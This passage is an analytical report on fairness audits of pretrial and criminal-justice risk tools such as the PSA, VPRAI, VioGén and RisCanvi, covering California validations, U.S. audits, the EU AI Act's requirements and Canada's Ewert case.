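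The separate county reports do give the direction of these differences, which sometimes differed between counties. In its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* for Los Angeles (2021), the Council found that black people were more likely to miss court than white people with the same PSA score. Its Sacramento report a year later found that they were less likely to. Compared with men with the same score, women in Los Angeles had lower rates of every outcome, but women in Sacramento were more likely to miss court or be arrested for a violent offense.

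Both counties used the same items and points, so the tool alone cannot explain the contrast. Their populations, police, courts and records differ, and the studies cover different periods. In Los Angeles, 7.1% of released people missed court, compared with 26.5% in Sacramento. Adjusting the PSA to fix the racial gap in missed court dates in one county would have made the gap worse in the other.

The results for arrests were more consistent. In both counties, black people had fewer new arrests than white people with the same score, but more new arrests for violence. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same minor offenses, the PSA overstates their risk of offending by more than the arrest figures indicate. The violence result is harder to interpret, partly because so few people had a new violent arrest that the estimates are imprecise.

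### How the Council tested for bias

SB 36 names no fairness criterion, which left the choice to the Council, and the Council in effect chose calibration within groups. In 2020, a workgroup of judges and court executives had described this as the test for disparate treatment. The workgroup recognized that a tool could pass this test and still affect groups unequally. It had planned two public hearings on risk tools that spring, but because of the pandemic it postponed both indefinitely and invited comments by email.

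By this test, the tools had mixed results in the Council's 2023 summary. The Council rated their accuracy as at least "generally acceptable" for all racial groups, but reported that in many cases the same score meant different risks for different groups. The errors often disadvantaged women and black people, whose actual risk at a given score was lower than other people's. In the Council's example, a score of 5 corresponded to about a 19% chance of a new conviction for a woman and 24% for a man.

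A woman with that score was about a fifth less likely to be convicted of a new offense than a man with the same score. If the developer had promised a difference of no more than five percentage points, this result would be so close to the limit that whether the tool passed could depend on rounding.

The Council's tests did not include false positive rates. Calculating them for most of the scores would have required a local cut-off, but the PSA's violence flag is already a yes-or-no result. In Los Angeles and Sacramento, black people received that flag more often than white or Hispanic people. Black people were also more likely to have a new violent arrest than white people with the same result, so by the calibration test the flag understated their risk. But it may also have wrongly marked a larger share of black people who had no such arrest.

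### What should a county do after a poor result?

The Council noted that the law "does not specify how counties should move forward" after an unsatisfactory validation. A county can keep a tool that does not meet its goals, or drop it and perhaps return to a worse system. It cannot safely change the tool's points on its own, because untested changes can make the tool invalid and the county may lack staff with the expertise to do the work properly. The Council therefore asked for money so that counties could hire researchers.

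The 2020 workgroup had called for minimum standards for validation and for studies that improve tools as well as test them. Its model was Virginia, where a validation led to the revised VPRAI, which the workgroup described as more accurate and fairer. The revised version may be both, but it still had significant racial differences in Alameda and San Mateo. Adding race or sex to the formula might correct such differences more directly, though the Council warned that this could be unconstitutional.

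A county could also change its policy instead of its tool. The Council cites a 2019 study by the Center for Court Innovation, whose researchers found that relying entirely on their own risk tool would affect racial groups unequally. They could eliminate the disparity by releasing everyone booked on less serious charges and using the scores only for people facing more serious ones. California tried something similar in April 2020, when the Council set bail at $0 for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies to reduce the number of people in jail during the pandemic.

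The Council argued against simply dropping the tools. The state constitution requires judges to consider a defendant's criminal record and likelihood of appearing in court whether or not they have a score. Researchers have measured the bias in risk tools, but the bias in other practices is often unknown. Rejecting a tool might therefore leave the same bias in place and make it "more difficult to see and address."

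The Council also stressed that large disparities arise before anyone calculates a score. California police arrested black people at a rate of 7,104 per 100,000, compared with 2,534 for white people. In the pilot counties, 46.8% of jail bookings of black people involved a felony charge, compared with 36% for white people. These figures are a good reason to look beyond the tool, but they are not a defense of it, because arrests affect both the criminal records that go into the scores and the outcomes researchers use to check them.

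The argument about visibility is a persuasive reason to keep collecting data, but it does not show that judges need to see the scores. The Council acknowledges that researchers can use a risk score to compare similar defendants of different races even if the judge never uses it. A county could stop using a poorly calibrated tool in bail hearings and still calculate the scores for research.

Years before the Council made this case, Upturn, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and several other organizations objected to proposed court rules on risk tools under an earlier bail law. In Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, they argued that the rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible and to protect civil rights.

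SB 36 sets no consequence for a tool that fails to reduce detention, whereas the Leadership Conference's 2018 rule calls for withdrawing it. California's validations could not show whether a tool had reduced detention, because they did not examine judges' decisions. The Council concluded that the pandemic had made it impossible to tell whether the tools increased or reduced bias in the system as a whole. Arrests, bookings and releases were disrupted just as the pilot was starting, and the Council lacked the data to measure bias in the earlier system.

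### The record since 2023

The Judicial Council of California sent its final pilot report to the Legislature in July 2023. The report said that 422,151 people had been assessed and described the program's overall impact as positive. By then the state was funding pretrial programs in every court, but the detailed annual reports did not expand in the same way, because the duty to provide data applies only where the state supplies enough money and the court can produce records of individual cases.

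In December 2024, only the pilot courts had the systems to meet that duty, according to the Judicial Council of California, and some of them had stopped sending the data. Kings, Modoc, Sierra and Tulare Counties had switched to summary figures, which the Council did not analyze. Los Angeles had paused in January 2023 while it upgraded its case management systems and was working to resume. Its absence matters most because it supplied half of the bookings in the eight-county summary.

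The 2024 report still covers more than 1.4 million jail bookings. It includes rates of court appearance and new arrests by risk score, sex and race, and refers readers to the validation studies for a full analysis of accuracy. It omits the required breakdown by ZIP code because about two-thirds of cases lacked one. The Judicial Council of California (2026) has since reported on the statewide program's fourth year, which ended in June 2025. Courts had more people to monitor than in the previous year, and many reviewed their policies or streamlined their work with other agencies.

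SB 36 requires validation every three years, so counties that validated their tools in 2021 or 2022 had to do so again by 2024 or 2025. It is unclear how many have.

New studies are needed because what a score means can change quickly. California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates* reports that a reminder system in Alameda County raised the court appearance rate from 47% to 87%. After an improvement of that size, a score that once meant an even chance of missing court would greatly overstate the risk.

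Alameda also changed its tool, from the revised VPRAI in the 2022 studies to the PSA in a later list from the Judicial Council of California (2024). Nevada and Sierra are on that list under both the ORAS-PAT and the PSA. Tulare is listed under the ORAS-PAT, although the 2023 bias report listed it under the PSA. Santa Barbara moved from the original VPRAI to the revised version during the pilot.

The lists don't include reasons for these changes, so they are not evidence that any county switched because of a poor validation. Changing tools can also make earlier results less useful. When Santa Barbara switched, the Council decided not to validate the original VPRAI there because the county no longer used it. Alameda's new tool also had racial differences in Los Angeles and Sacramento, and only local data can show whether it has them in Alameda.

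Even the outcome figures are in dispute in San Francisco, which uses the PSA but was not in the pilot. According to the sheriff's data, 94% of the people served by the city's pretrial agency in 2025 stayed safe, meaning that no court arraigned them on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. San Francisco Superior Court's *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) counts new arrests instead and puts the figure at 69.5% (5,521 of 7,946 cases), which the court calls preliminary. Much of the gap may come from arrests that never led to an arraignment, so both figures could be correct. A validation that used the court's definition would show a failure rate for the agency's clients about five times as high as one that used the sheriff's.

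## What have developers in the rest of the United States claimed, and what did audits find?

Outside California, developers have promoted pretrial risk tools as "race and gender neutral" without saying how to test the claim, so researchers have had to choose the tests. Most published results concern the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and they differ by place. In Kentucky, a given PSA score indicated nearly the same risk for black and white defendants, but the tool's error rates differed by race. In Cook County, Illinois, the error rates were closer, but the risk indicated by a given score differed more.

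### What the PSA's developer promised

In June 2015, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, announced that 21 more jurisdictions would adopt it. Its press release, *More than 20 cities and states adopt risk assessment tool* (2015), describes the PSA as having "proven to be both race- and gender-neutral", but gives no figures by race or sex and names no fairness criterion. In it, the chief judge of Cook County's circuit court looks forward to receiving "an entirely objective risk assessment score".

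A slide presentation posted by North Carolina Courts (2016) explains "neutral" in two ways. It says the PSA accurately classifies people's risk whatever their race or gender, which suggests calibration within groups. It also says the tool "does not have a discriminatory impact", which suggests equal flagging rates, since lawyers use "impact" for differences in how a rule affects groups. An imperfect but useful tool cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ between groups.

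*Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) notes that the foundation reported similar rearrest rates across races in its early studies, and no tendency to overclassify minority defendants. The foundation published nothing that would let outsiders verify these claims.

For the first few years, outsiders could not see how the PSA worked. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues report in *The Public Safety Assessment* that the foundation gave pilot courts the factors, weights and scoring rules but made them sign nondisclosure forms. San Francisco's court, which began using the tool in 2016, signed an agreement not to disclose "any information about the Tool", including how it was developed.

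The San Francisco agreement became more widely known through *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), in which the law professors Brauneis and Goodman used public records requests to test how much governments would reveal about their algorithms. Many governments replied that they had no relevant records, and others said that contracts prevented them from releasing some or all of the information, according to Benton's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark*. Goodman concluded that governments were failing to stand up for their own interests and those of citizens. If the governments that reported having no records were correct, they had not documented how they chose or used the tools, and publishing a formula would not provide that documentation.

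The foundation later put the PSA's factors, weights and scoring rules on its website. In July 2018, when more than 600 jurisdictions had expressed interest, it also opened its implementation materials to everyone, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions* (2018). Later that month, in response to the civil rights groups' statement on risk tools, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) said it shared the groups' goals of transparency and of reducing racial bias in the pretrial process.

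As of Hamilton's 2021 article, however, the foundation had not released the data its developers used to build the PSA. Outsiders can now recalculate a person's score but cannot check the evidence for the 2015 claim. That evidence may also apply less well to defendants outside the federal courts. About 900,000 of the roughly 1.5 million cases in the data were federal, and the federal courts' own researchers had found federal defendants different enough from others to need a separate tool.

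### The first published test, in Kentucky

DeMichele and colleagues at the research institute RTI International describe their Kentucky study as the first validation of the PSA. They examined 164,597 cases in which a person booked between July 2013 and December 2014 was released before trial. Another 75,662 people stayed in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The area under the curve was about 0.65 for both missed court dates and new arrests, and 0.66 for new violent arrests.

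The table shows the share of released people at each score who had the outcome it predicts.

| Score | Missed court: black | Missed court: white | New arrest: black | New arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% |

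If the foundation had promised calibration by race within five percentage points, the PSA would have met that standard at every score. The largest racial gap is 4.7 points, among people with a missed-court score of 1. On the violence scale, the largest gap is 1.2 points. The PSA would also have met the same standard by sex, since rates for men and women never differ by more than 3.3 points on any of the three scales.

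The result would have been different if the promise had been about ratios. Black defendants with a missed-court score of 1 were 1.7 times as likely to miss court as white defendants with that score. At the lowest violence score, they were about twice as likely to have a new violent arrest (0.9% against 0.4%). These risks are small in absolute terms, which is a reason to give the ratios less weight.

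At the same score, black defendants had slightly fewer new arrests than white defendants but more new violent arrests. The differences were in the same direction in California's results for Los Angeles and Sacramento.

DeMichele and colleagues stated a definition of bias taken from professional standards for psychological testing. Under those standards, a group difference in either the intercept or the slope of the line linking scores to outcomes is predictive bias. By that definition, they found racial bias on all three scales. At the same score, white defendants had 14% higher odds of a new arrest than black defendants and 36% lower odds of a new violent arrest. On the missed-court scale, the slopes also differed. The score underestimated black defendants' risk at the bottom of the scale, and the lines for the two groups crossed at a score of about 4.

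The summaries of the study are more favorable. Its abstract reports "no significant differences" by race for new arrests and new violent arrests. *PSA Research*, a list of studies kept by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the tool's users, says the PSA predicts these outcomes "equally well" for black and white people. Both statements are defensible if only a difference in slopes counts as bias, but the researchers had adopted a different definition.

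The study was also not fully independent, because the foundation funded it and supplied the data. Luminosity, the company that helped develop the PSA, had already matched people to their criminal histories and decided which risk factors each person had. The researchers recalculated the scores from those factors, so they could have found a scoring error but not a faulty match. Hamilton adds that the PSA's developers adjusted it partly on Kentucky data, which may make it look better there than elsewhere.

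Being under 23 adds 2 points to the PSA's new-arrest score, but in Kentucky it had no correlation with new arrests. Those 2 points put the hypothetical 22-year-old defendant at level 5 instead of level 4. The item may still be useful, because young people have had less time to acquire a record, so youth could add information once the tool has counted convictions. An auditor could test this by dropping the item and checking whether the predictions get worse.

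Later work on Kentucky has examined more than calibration. DeMichele and Baumgartner (2021), in *Bias testing of the public safety assessment*, used the same cases to compare five measures of error by race, and concluded that the debate's main problem is a lack of standards for assessing bias. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Where's the Bias*, report no evidence of bias by sex in Kentucky. The one difference by sex in their earlier study was that men had 69% higher odds of a new violent arrest than women with the same violence score.

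### The same tool in Kentucky and Cook County

Hamilton, an outside researcher, based her 2021 study on published figures. She took the Kentucky numbers from the tables of DeMichele and colleagues, and the Cook County records from spreadsheets that officials had posted online. The officials had posted them to show that releasing more people had not raised arrest rates, and their own report did not examine the tool's accuracy or racial fairness. A grant from the Koch Foundation, which does not own the PSA, supported Hamilton's work.

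She analyzed the PSA's new-arrest score for about 161,000 released people in Kentucky, 83% of them white, and about 36,000 in Cook County, 82% of them black. She treated scores of 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 and 6 as high. In the table below, only people scored as high risk count as flagged, and the error rates are calculated from the shares of correct predictions she reports.

| | Kentucky: black | Kentucky: white | Cook County: black | Cook County: white |
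|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11.1% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 13.2% |
| New arrest, low risk | 5.3% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| New arrest, medium risk | 11.9% | 13.0% | 21.5% | 16.1% |
| New arrest, high risk | 21.0% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Share flagged | 16.2% | 9.9% | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| False positive rate | 14.4% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
| False negative rate | 69.5% | 79.8% | 83.8% | 83.7% |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the PSA meets calibration but not error rate balance in Kentucky, and the reverse in Cook County. In Kentucky, it is calibrated to within about one point at every level, but the gaps in error rates are 5.7 points for false positives and 10.3 for false negatives. In Cook County, those gaps are 3.5 and 0.1 points, but the PSA narrowly fails calibration at the low and medium levels. A developer who had promised either criterion nationwide would have met it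 in only one of the two places.

The Kentucky result arises because the PSA classifies a larger share of black defendants as high risk. Unequal base rates cannot explain it, because the base rates are almost the same for the two races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used invented populations with the same pattern to show that equal base rates do not guarantee equal errors.

In Cook County, a black defendant at low risk was almost as likely to be rearrested as a white defendant at medium risk. The score therefore underestimated black defendants' risk of arrest, which would tend to help them at a bail hearing. Whether it also underestimated their risk of offending depends on how evenly Chicago's police make arrests. The score was also poor at predicting which black defendants would be arrested. Its area under the curve was 0.56 for black defendants and 0.61 for white defendants, where guessing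 would give 0.5.

Hamilton judged the gaps mainly by statistical significance, not by a fixed tolerance, and concluded that the PSA "is not race-free". In samples this large, even small gaps can be significant, such as the one-point difference at Kentucky's low and medium levels, which is too small for a judge to notice. In Cook County, she reports the 2.3-point gap among high-risk people as significant in one table and not significant in another. Only about 600 white defendants were in that category, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

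Her finding on flagging rates is more reliable because it covers everyone whom Cook County scored, including people who stayed in jail. The PSA rated 42% of white defendants and 25% of black defendants low risk. The foundation's press release did not define "neutral", but this result contradicts the North Carolina slides' claim that the tool has no discriminatory impact, if "impact" refers to how the tool classifies people. Hamilton attributes the gap to criminal history, which accounts for 11 of the 13 possible points.

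The high-risk label is a problem for defendants of every race. In both places, at least 74% of people who received it had no new arrest. Except when comparing classifications, the study covers only released people, and it does not follow everyone for the same length of time. If black defendants' cases took longer in Cook County, their higher arrest rates would partly reflect the extra time.

### Tests in other places

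Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says the consistency of the PSA's validation studies should give practitioners confidence in the tool. The studies consistently find that people with higher scores miss more court dates and are arrested more often, but their findings on race and sex are less consistent. The organization's list of studies does not include Hamilton's.

One of the more informative studies covers Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo. It found that the PSA predicted new arrests equally well for black and white people. On the missed-court scale, as in Kentucky, black people missed court more often than white people at low scores and less often at the highest. False positives were more common among black people, and false negatives were more common among women. The researchers also tried to reproduce an earlier report on the county's results but could not. The study was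 not independent, because one of the researchers, Christopher Lowenkamp, had helped lead the PSA's development, but its findings were not especially favorable to the tool.

Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen studied three other counties for the organization's program:

- In Harris County, Texas, with more than 60,000 cases, they found equal prediction by race and sex for new arrests and new violent arrests. The racial differences for missed court dates were small or inconsistent in direction.
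- In Kane County, Illinois, with more than 13,000 cases, some measures favored black people and others favored white people. The researchers could not confirm that the PSA was equally valid for both groups, or that it was not.
- In McLean County, Illinois, with more than 6,000 cases, they found only "weak evidence" that the PSA classified black and white people, or men and women, equally well.

The two Illinois studies lacked statewide arrest records, so a person arrested in another county could count as a success. This flaw is more basic than the choice of fairness criterion because if one group travels or moves between counties more often, its risk will look too low under every test that uses arrests.

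RTI researchers also tested the PSA on 26,336 people booked in 2017 and 2018 in Fulton County, Georgia, and in Pierce and Thurston Counties, Washington. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues compared groups such as black men and white women. The courts were not yet using the PSA, so the researchers calculated the scores from old records. This is an advantage because the scores could not have influenced who went free. Arnold Ventures, as the foundation is now called, paid for the study, but the researchers had no part in developing the tool.

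The study began with something close to a fairness proposition, that a significant difference between groups in how the scores predict outcomes "would call into question the use of the tools". The researchers then found such a difference in one county, where black men had more new arrests than white men at low scores and fewer at high scores. The scale for missed court dates was also significantly less accurate there for black men than for white women, with areas under the curve of 0.603 and 0.685 respectively. That county's figures closely match those for Fulton County, where a separate report had found no evidence of bias by race or sex. The researchers still concluded that the study supports the PSA, because almost all of their other comparisons showed no significant difference.

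The researchers have a point, since two differences in one county are weak evidence against a national tool, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in new arrests. The study ran 33 tests of whether the scores predicted outcomes differently for another group than for white men. With a significance threshold of 0.1%, the chance of even one false positive was about 3% if the tests were independent. The researchers had not said how many failures would be too many, which let them treat these two as unimportant after seeing them. A fairness proposition would need to set that limit beforehand.

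The strict threshold also makes real differences harder to find. In the earlier audit example, 1,090 people per group gave an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 20% and 25% at the usual 5% threshold. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 31%, and getting back to 80% would take about 2,370 people per group. Thurston County had only 3,066 released people in total. DeMichele and colleagues used the same threshold in Kentucky, where they described a racial gap in the violence scale's accuracy as large but not significant. Its p-value was 0.015, which many researchers would have counted as evidence of a difference.

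New Jersey uses the PSA statewide, and its judiciary reports on the results each year. Its 2019 report found that 9% of released people with a new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge, compared with 53% of those with a score of 6. In Kentucky, only 26% of people who scored 6 had a new arrest, so the same score can correspond to very different risks. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's summary says that the New Jersey report contains data on fairness, and that black people still made up 55% of the state's jail population. The summary doesn't give outcome rates by race at each score, which a reader would need to check calibration. Independent audits of the New Jersey scores against a stated fairness criterion are hard to find.

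Researchers studied 6,000 felony cases in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that ended between July 2017 and March 2019. They found that higher risk scores were associated with more pretrial failures. The study's summary does not mention a comparison by race or sex.

The PSA's new-arrest score counts convictions from a person's whole life. In 2023, DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues tested shorter periods, from one to ten years, on jail records from a large jurisdiction. Shorter periods reduced the share of black people whom the tool scored as high risk, with no loss in predictive validity. The same period would apply to everyone, so the change avoids the constitutional problem of using a different cut-off for each race. It would not guarantee calibration or equal error rates, but the finding suggests that some of the gap in flagging rates comes from old convictions that add little to the predictions.

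### Virginia, New York City and the federal courts

Virginia's revised instrument, like the PSA, was labeled neutral. In 2016 Luminosity, its developer, published a report by Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance called *Race and Gender Neutral Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Supervision*. The title applies "neutral" to the release recommendations as well as the score, and those recommendations also depend on the Praxis, the state's release matrix. An auditor could therefore show that the scores were calibrated by race and still not know whether the recommendations were neutral.

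The California tests, the clearest outside check on the revised scores, found significant racial differences in both Alameda and San Mateo Counties. Those results do not disprove a claim of neutrality in Virginia, where the population and courts differ, but they show that the instrument is not neutral everywhere. Virginia's planned switch to the PSA makes a thorough new audit less likely.

In New York City, Kristian Lum and Tarak Shah tested the tool that helped decide who could enter supervised release, an alternative to jail. They tested it against several fairness criteria, so the city could not respond, as Northpointe did in 2016, that the auditors had relied on a single unsuitable one. The tool failed many common criteria, and false positives were a particular problem for black defendants. Lum and Shah also questioned its use of felony rearrest as the outcome, given the racial disparities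 in arrests. The city's later release assessment predicts missed court dates instead, which avoids that objection.

Many of these tools and tests come from a small group of people. Marie VanNostrand worked on Virginia's revision and, with Lowenkamp, led the development of the PSA. Lowenkamp also helped build the federal courts' pretrial tool from the records of 565,178 defendants, and he and Thomas Cohen later tested that tool for bias. In 2016, he and two other researchers defended COMPAS against ProPublica, arguing that it was calibrated. Their experience is valuable, and nothing suggests that anyone misreported a result. But people who have spent years building tools to one standard are likely to test them against that standard, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the criterion.

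### The claims and audits compared

The foundation called the PSA neutral about three years before DeMichele and colleagues completed the first outside validation. In Virginia, the developer claimed neutrality in its own study. Neither developer gave a fairness criterion with its claim, so the researchers chose the criteria used for the results below.

| Tool and place | Developer's claim | Auditor | Data public? | Result |
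|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, Kentucky | "Race- and gender-neutral"; no criterion | DeMichele and colleagues; outside the developer, but with its data and money | Summary tables only | Calibrated within five points; racial bias on all three scales by the researchers' definition |
| PSA, Kentucky | Same | Hamilton; independent | Used published tables | New-arrest score calibrated within about one point; error rates unequal |
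| PSA, Cook County | Same | Hamilton; independent | Yes, posted by the county | Error rates within five points; calibration narrowly outside |
| PSA, three counties in two states | Same | DeMichele and colleagues; funded by the PSA's owner | Not stated | Two significant differences, both involving black men in one county |
| PSA, Lucas County | Same | A team that included a developer of the PSA | Not stated | Equal prediction of new arrests by race; more false positives among black people |
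| PSA, New Jersey | Same | The state judiciary, which runs the program | Annual reports | Higher scores mean more new charges; no independent fairness audit found |
| Revised VPRAI, Alameda and San Mateo | "Race and gender neutral"; no criterion | Judicial Council of California; not the developer, but it ran the pilot | Published reports | Racial differences on four and three of six outcomes |
| Supervised release tool, New York City | No stated criterion found | Lum and Shah; independent | Not stated | Failed many common criteria |

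## What do other countries require of court risk tools?

The European Union will require developers of many criminal justice risk tools to set their tests and pass marks before testing begins. Such a rule would have prevented some of the American arguments over what "neutral" meant. But developers will choose the tests themselves, and the public may never see them. Canada and Colombia have no comparable law on these tools, though Canada's Supreme Court has ruled on risk assessment in prisons.

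Much of the evidence from abroad concerns decisions other than bail:

| Tool | Who uses it | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| PRiSMA, Colombia | Prosecutors | Whether to ask a judge for pretrial detention |
| VioGén, Spain | Police | Protection for women who report abuse by a partner; courts may also see the result when considering protection orders |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison staff | Prison leave and parole |
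| Five tools in *Ewert v. Canada* | Federal prison service | Security level and release from prison |

### Does the EU ban risk tools?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime, though some commentators say it bans all of them. Article 5, as it appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, prohibits AI systems that predict offending "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as behavior. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

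The European Commission's *Recital 42*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. It lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the traits that cannot justify a prediction by themselves.

The Act also regulates the tools that some commentators think it bans. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list of "high-risk" uses, which are legal but subject to extra duties. Point 6(d) covers law enforcement tools that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of that person. This entry would be unnecessary if Article 5 banned all such tools. Point 6(a) covers tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and point 8(a) covers tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law.

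In published examples, the European Commission classifies recidivism tools for criminal courts, prisons and probation officers as high-risk. The example closest to bail is a tool that scores detained young suspects to help police decide what to do with them. The Commission considers it lawful because officials weigh the score with other information and already have verifiable facts linking the suspect to a crime. On that reasoning, a tool like Virginia's VPRAI would probably be high-risk, not banned. A defense lawyer could still argue that a judge who always follows the score is relying solely on profiling. The examples are guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

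A score that predicts only missed court dates is harder to classify. Article 5 and point 6(d) both concern offending, so perhaps neither applies unless missing court is itself a crime. The score could still be high-risk under point 8(a) if it helps a judge apply bail law to a particular defendant.

A tool can be high-risk under the Act even if a judge makes the decision. The Act exempts some listed tools that do not materially influence decisions, but never tools that profile people. It is less clear whether a fixed table of points, like the PSA, counts as an AI system. The Act has rules for high-risk systems that involve no model training, so it may cover a tool that does not use machine learning.

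### What must a developer declare?

The Act calls developers "providers" and gives them four duties that bear on fairness:

| Duty | What the developer must do | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | Regulators, through the technical file |
| Data | Look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and reduce them | Regulators, through the technical file |
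| Technical file | Record the metrics used for discriminatory impacts, and accuracy for specific groups | Regulators |
| Instructions for use | Declare the tool's accuracy and how the developer measured it | The court or agency using the tool |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to also describe performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical file to include, without that qualification, the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

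The rules on testing and the technical file together come close to requiring a fairness proposition. A developer must set its metrics and thresholds before testing and must measure discriminatory impact. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes the Act as combining traditional non-discrimination law with fairness concepts from machine learning. But the Act does not name a fairness criterion or a tolerance, so the developer decides which criterion its tool must satisfy. The PSA's developer, for example, could choose calibration, which the tool met in Kentucky, over error rate balance, which it did not meet.

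The Act does not require a public audit either. Under Article 43, developers of law enforcement and court tools assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner. Regulators can ask for the evidence. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents through the regulator when they need them for their work. These bodies could therefore learn which metric a developer had chosen and challenge it, even if defendants could not.

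The amendments also allow developers of high-risk tools, and the courts and agencies that use them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. This could help with the poor race and ethnicity records that make audits unreliable. However, nobody else is allowed access to the data, and whoever holds it must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. An independent auditor would therefore need some other legal basis to examine the same records, which might already have been deleted.

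### What will the public see?

Developers must register high-risk tools in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts law enforcement tools in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. This section excludes tools for the administration of justice, such as those under point 8(a).

The difference matters because the registration form normally includes the electronic instructions for use, which contain the accuracy figures. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that these instructions are not required for law enforcement tools. Anyone should be able to read a bail tool's declared accuracy, and perhaps its performance by group, if the tool falls under point 8(a), but the public will see neither if it falls under point 6(d).

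The Commission lists its example of a recidivism tool for criminal courts under point 6, which suggests that such tools belong in the restricted section, out of public view. A court could argue that this section covers only tools "in the areas of law enforcement" and that judging a bail application is not law enforcement. Whether Europeans can check a developer's claims about a bail tool at all may depend on which reading is correct.

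### When do the rules apply?

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. A tool already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities use the tool, they and the developer must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

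The postponement does not mention the registration article. But that article depends on the postponed rules for deciding which tools are high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

### Spain's outside audits

VioGén and RisCanvi closely match the Commission's examples of high-risk tools, although the Commission names neither. Both predate the AI Act, so unless their designs change significantly, the authorities may have until 2030 to comply. Outsiders have already tried to audit them without the access that the Act will give regulators.

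Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again. A police officer answers a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she receives. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. The ministry claims that the system predicts risk, but no public fairness criterion for it is easy to find.

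Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* in 2022. The ministry did not give them the system's data, so they relied on public records and interviews, including with 31 women who had been through the process. They reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. This is evidence that the score largely determines the outcome, but it does not show whether the score is right or treats groups of women equally.

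In 2024, the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. That share, 56%, is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy, although it resembles a false negative rate for homicide. VioGén predicts repeated violence in general, most of which is not fatal. Police protection may also have saved some of the women with higher scores, which would leave a larger share of low scores among those killed. An auditor would need records of all the women assessed, including the protection each received, to separate these explanations.

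RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prison service has used since 2009 to classify prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, has had a more direct test of group fairness. In *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool with Machine Learning* (2021), Marzieh Karimi-Haghighi and Carlos Castillo compared RisCanvi's hand-built formula with new models trained on prison records. The new models predicted slightly better, with areas under the curve of 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.73 for any reoffending, but they could easily introduce disparities between Spanish and foreign prisoners or between younger and older ones.

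The researchers then adjusted the new models to reduce differences between groups in the average scores of people who did not reoffend, while keeping the scores calibrated. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues allows this because the adjustment did not also equalize the average scores of people who did reoffend. The study shows that a developer could promise both calibration and one kind of error balance, but not that RisCanvi itself provides both.

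Eticas published an audit of RisCanvi in 2024, again without the system's full data. Its interviews suggested that many prisoners did not know about a tool that could affect their release. Eticas also questioned whether the scores were reliable enough for such decisions. The first finding is stronger because interviews can establish what prisoners know, while testing reliability requires individual scores and outcomes. Under the AI Act, both Spanish tools would probably be registered in the closed section of the database, so registration would not give future outside auditors the data Eticas lacked.

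### Canada's duty to do the research

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what a public body must know about a tool before relying on it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people. The prison service had known of such concerns since 2000 but had not resolved them, and it kept using the tools.

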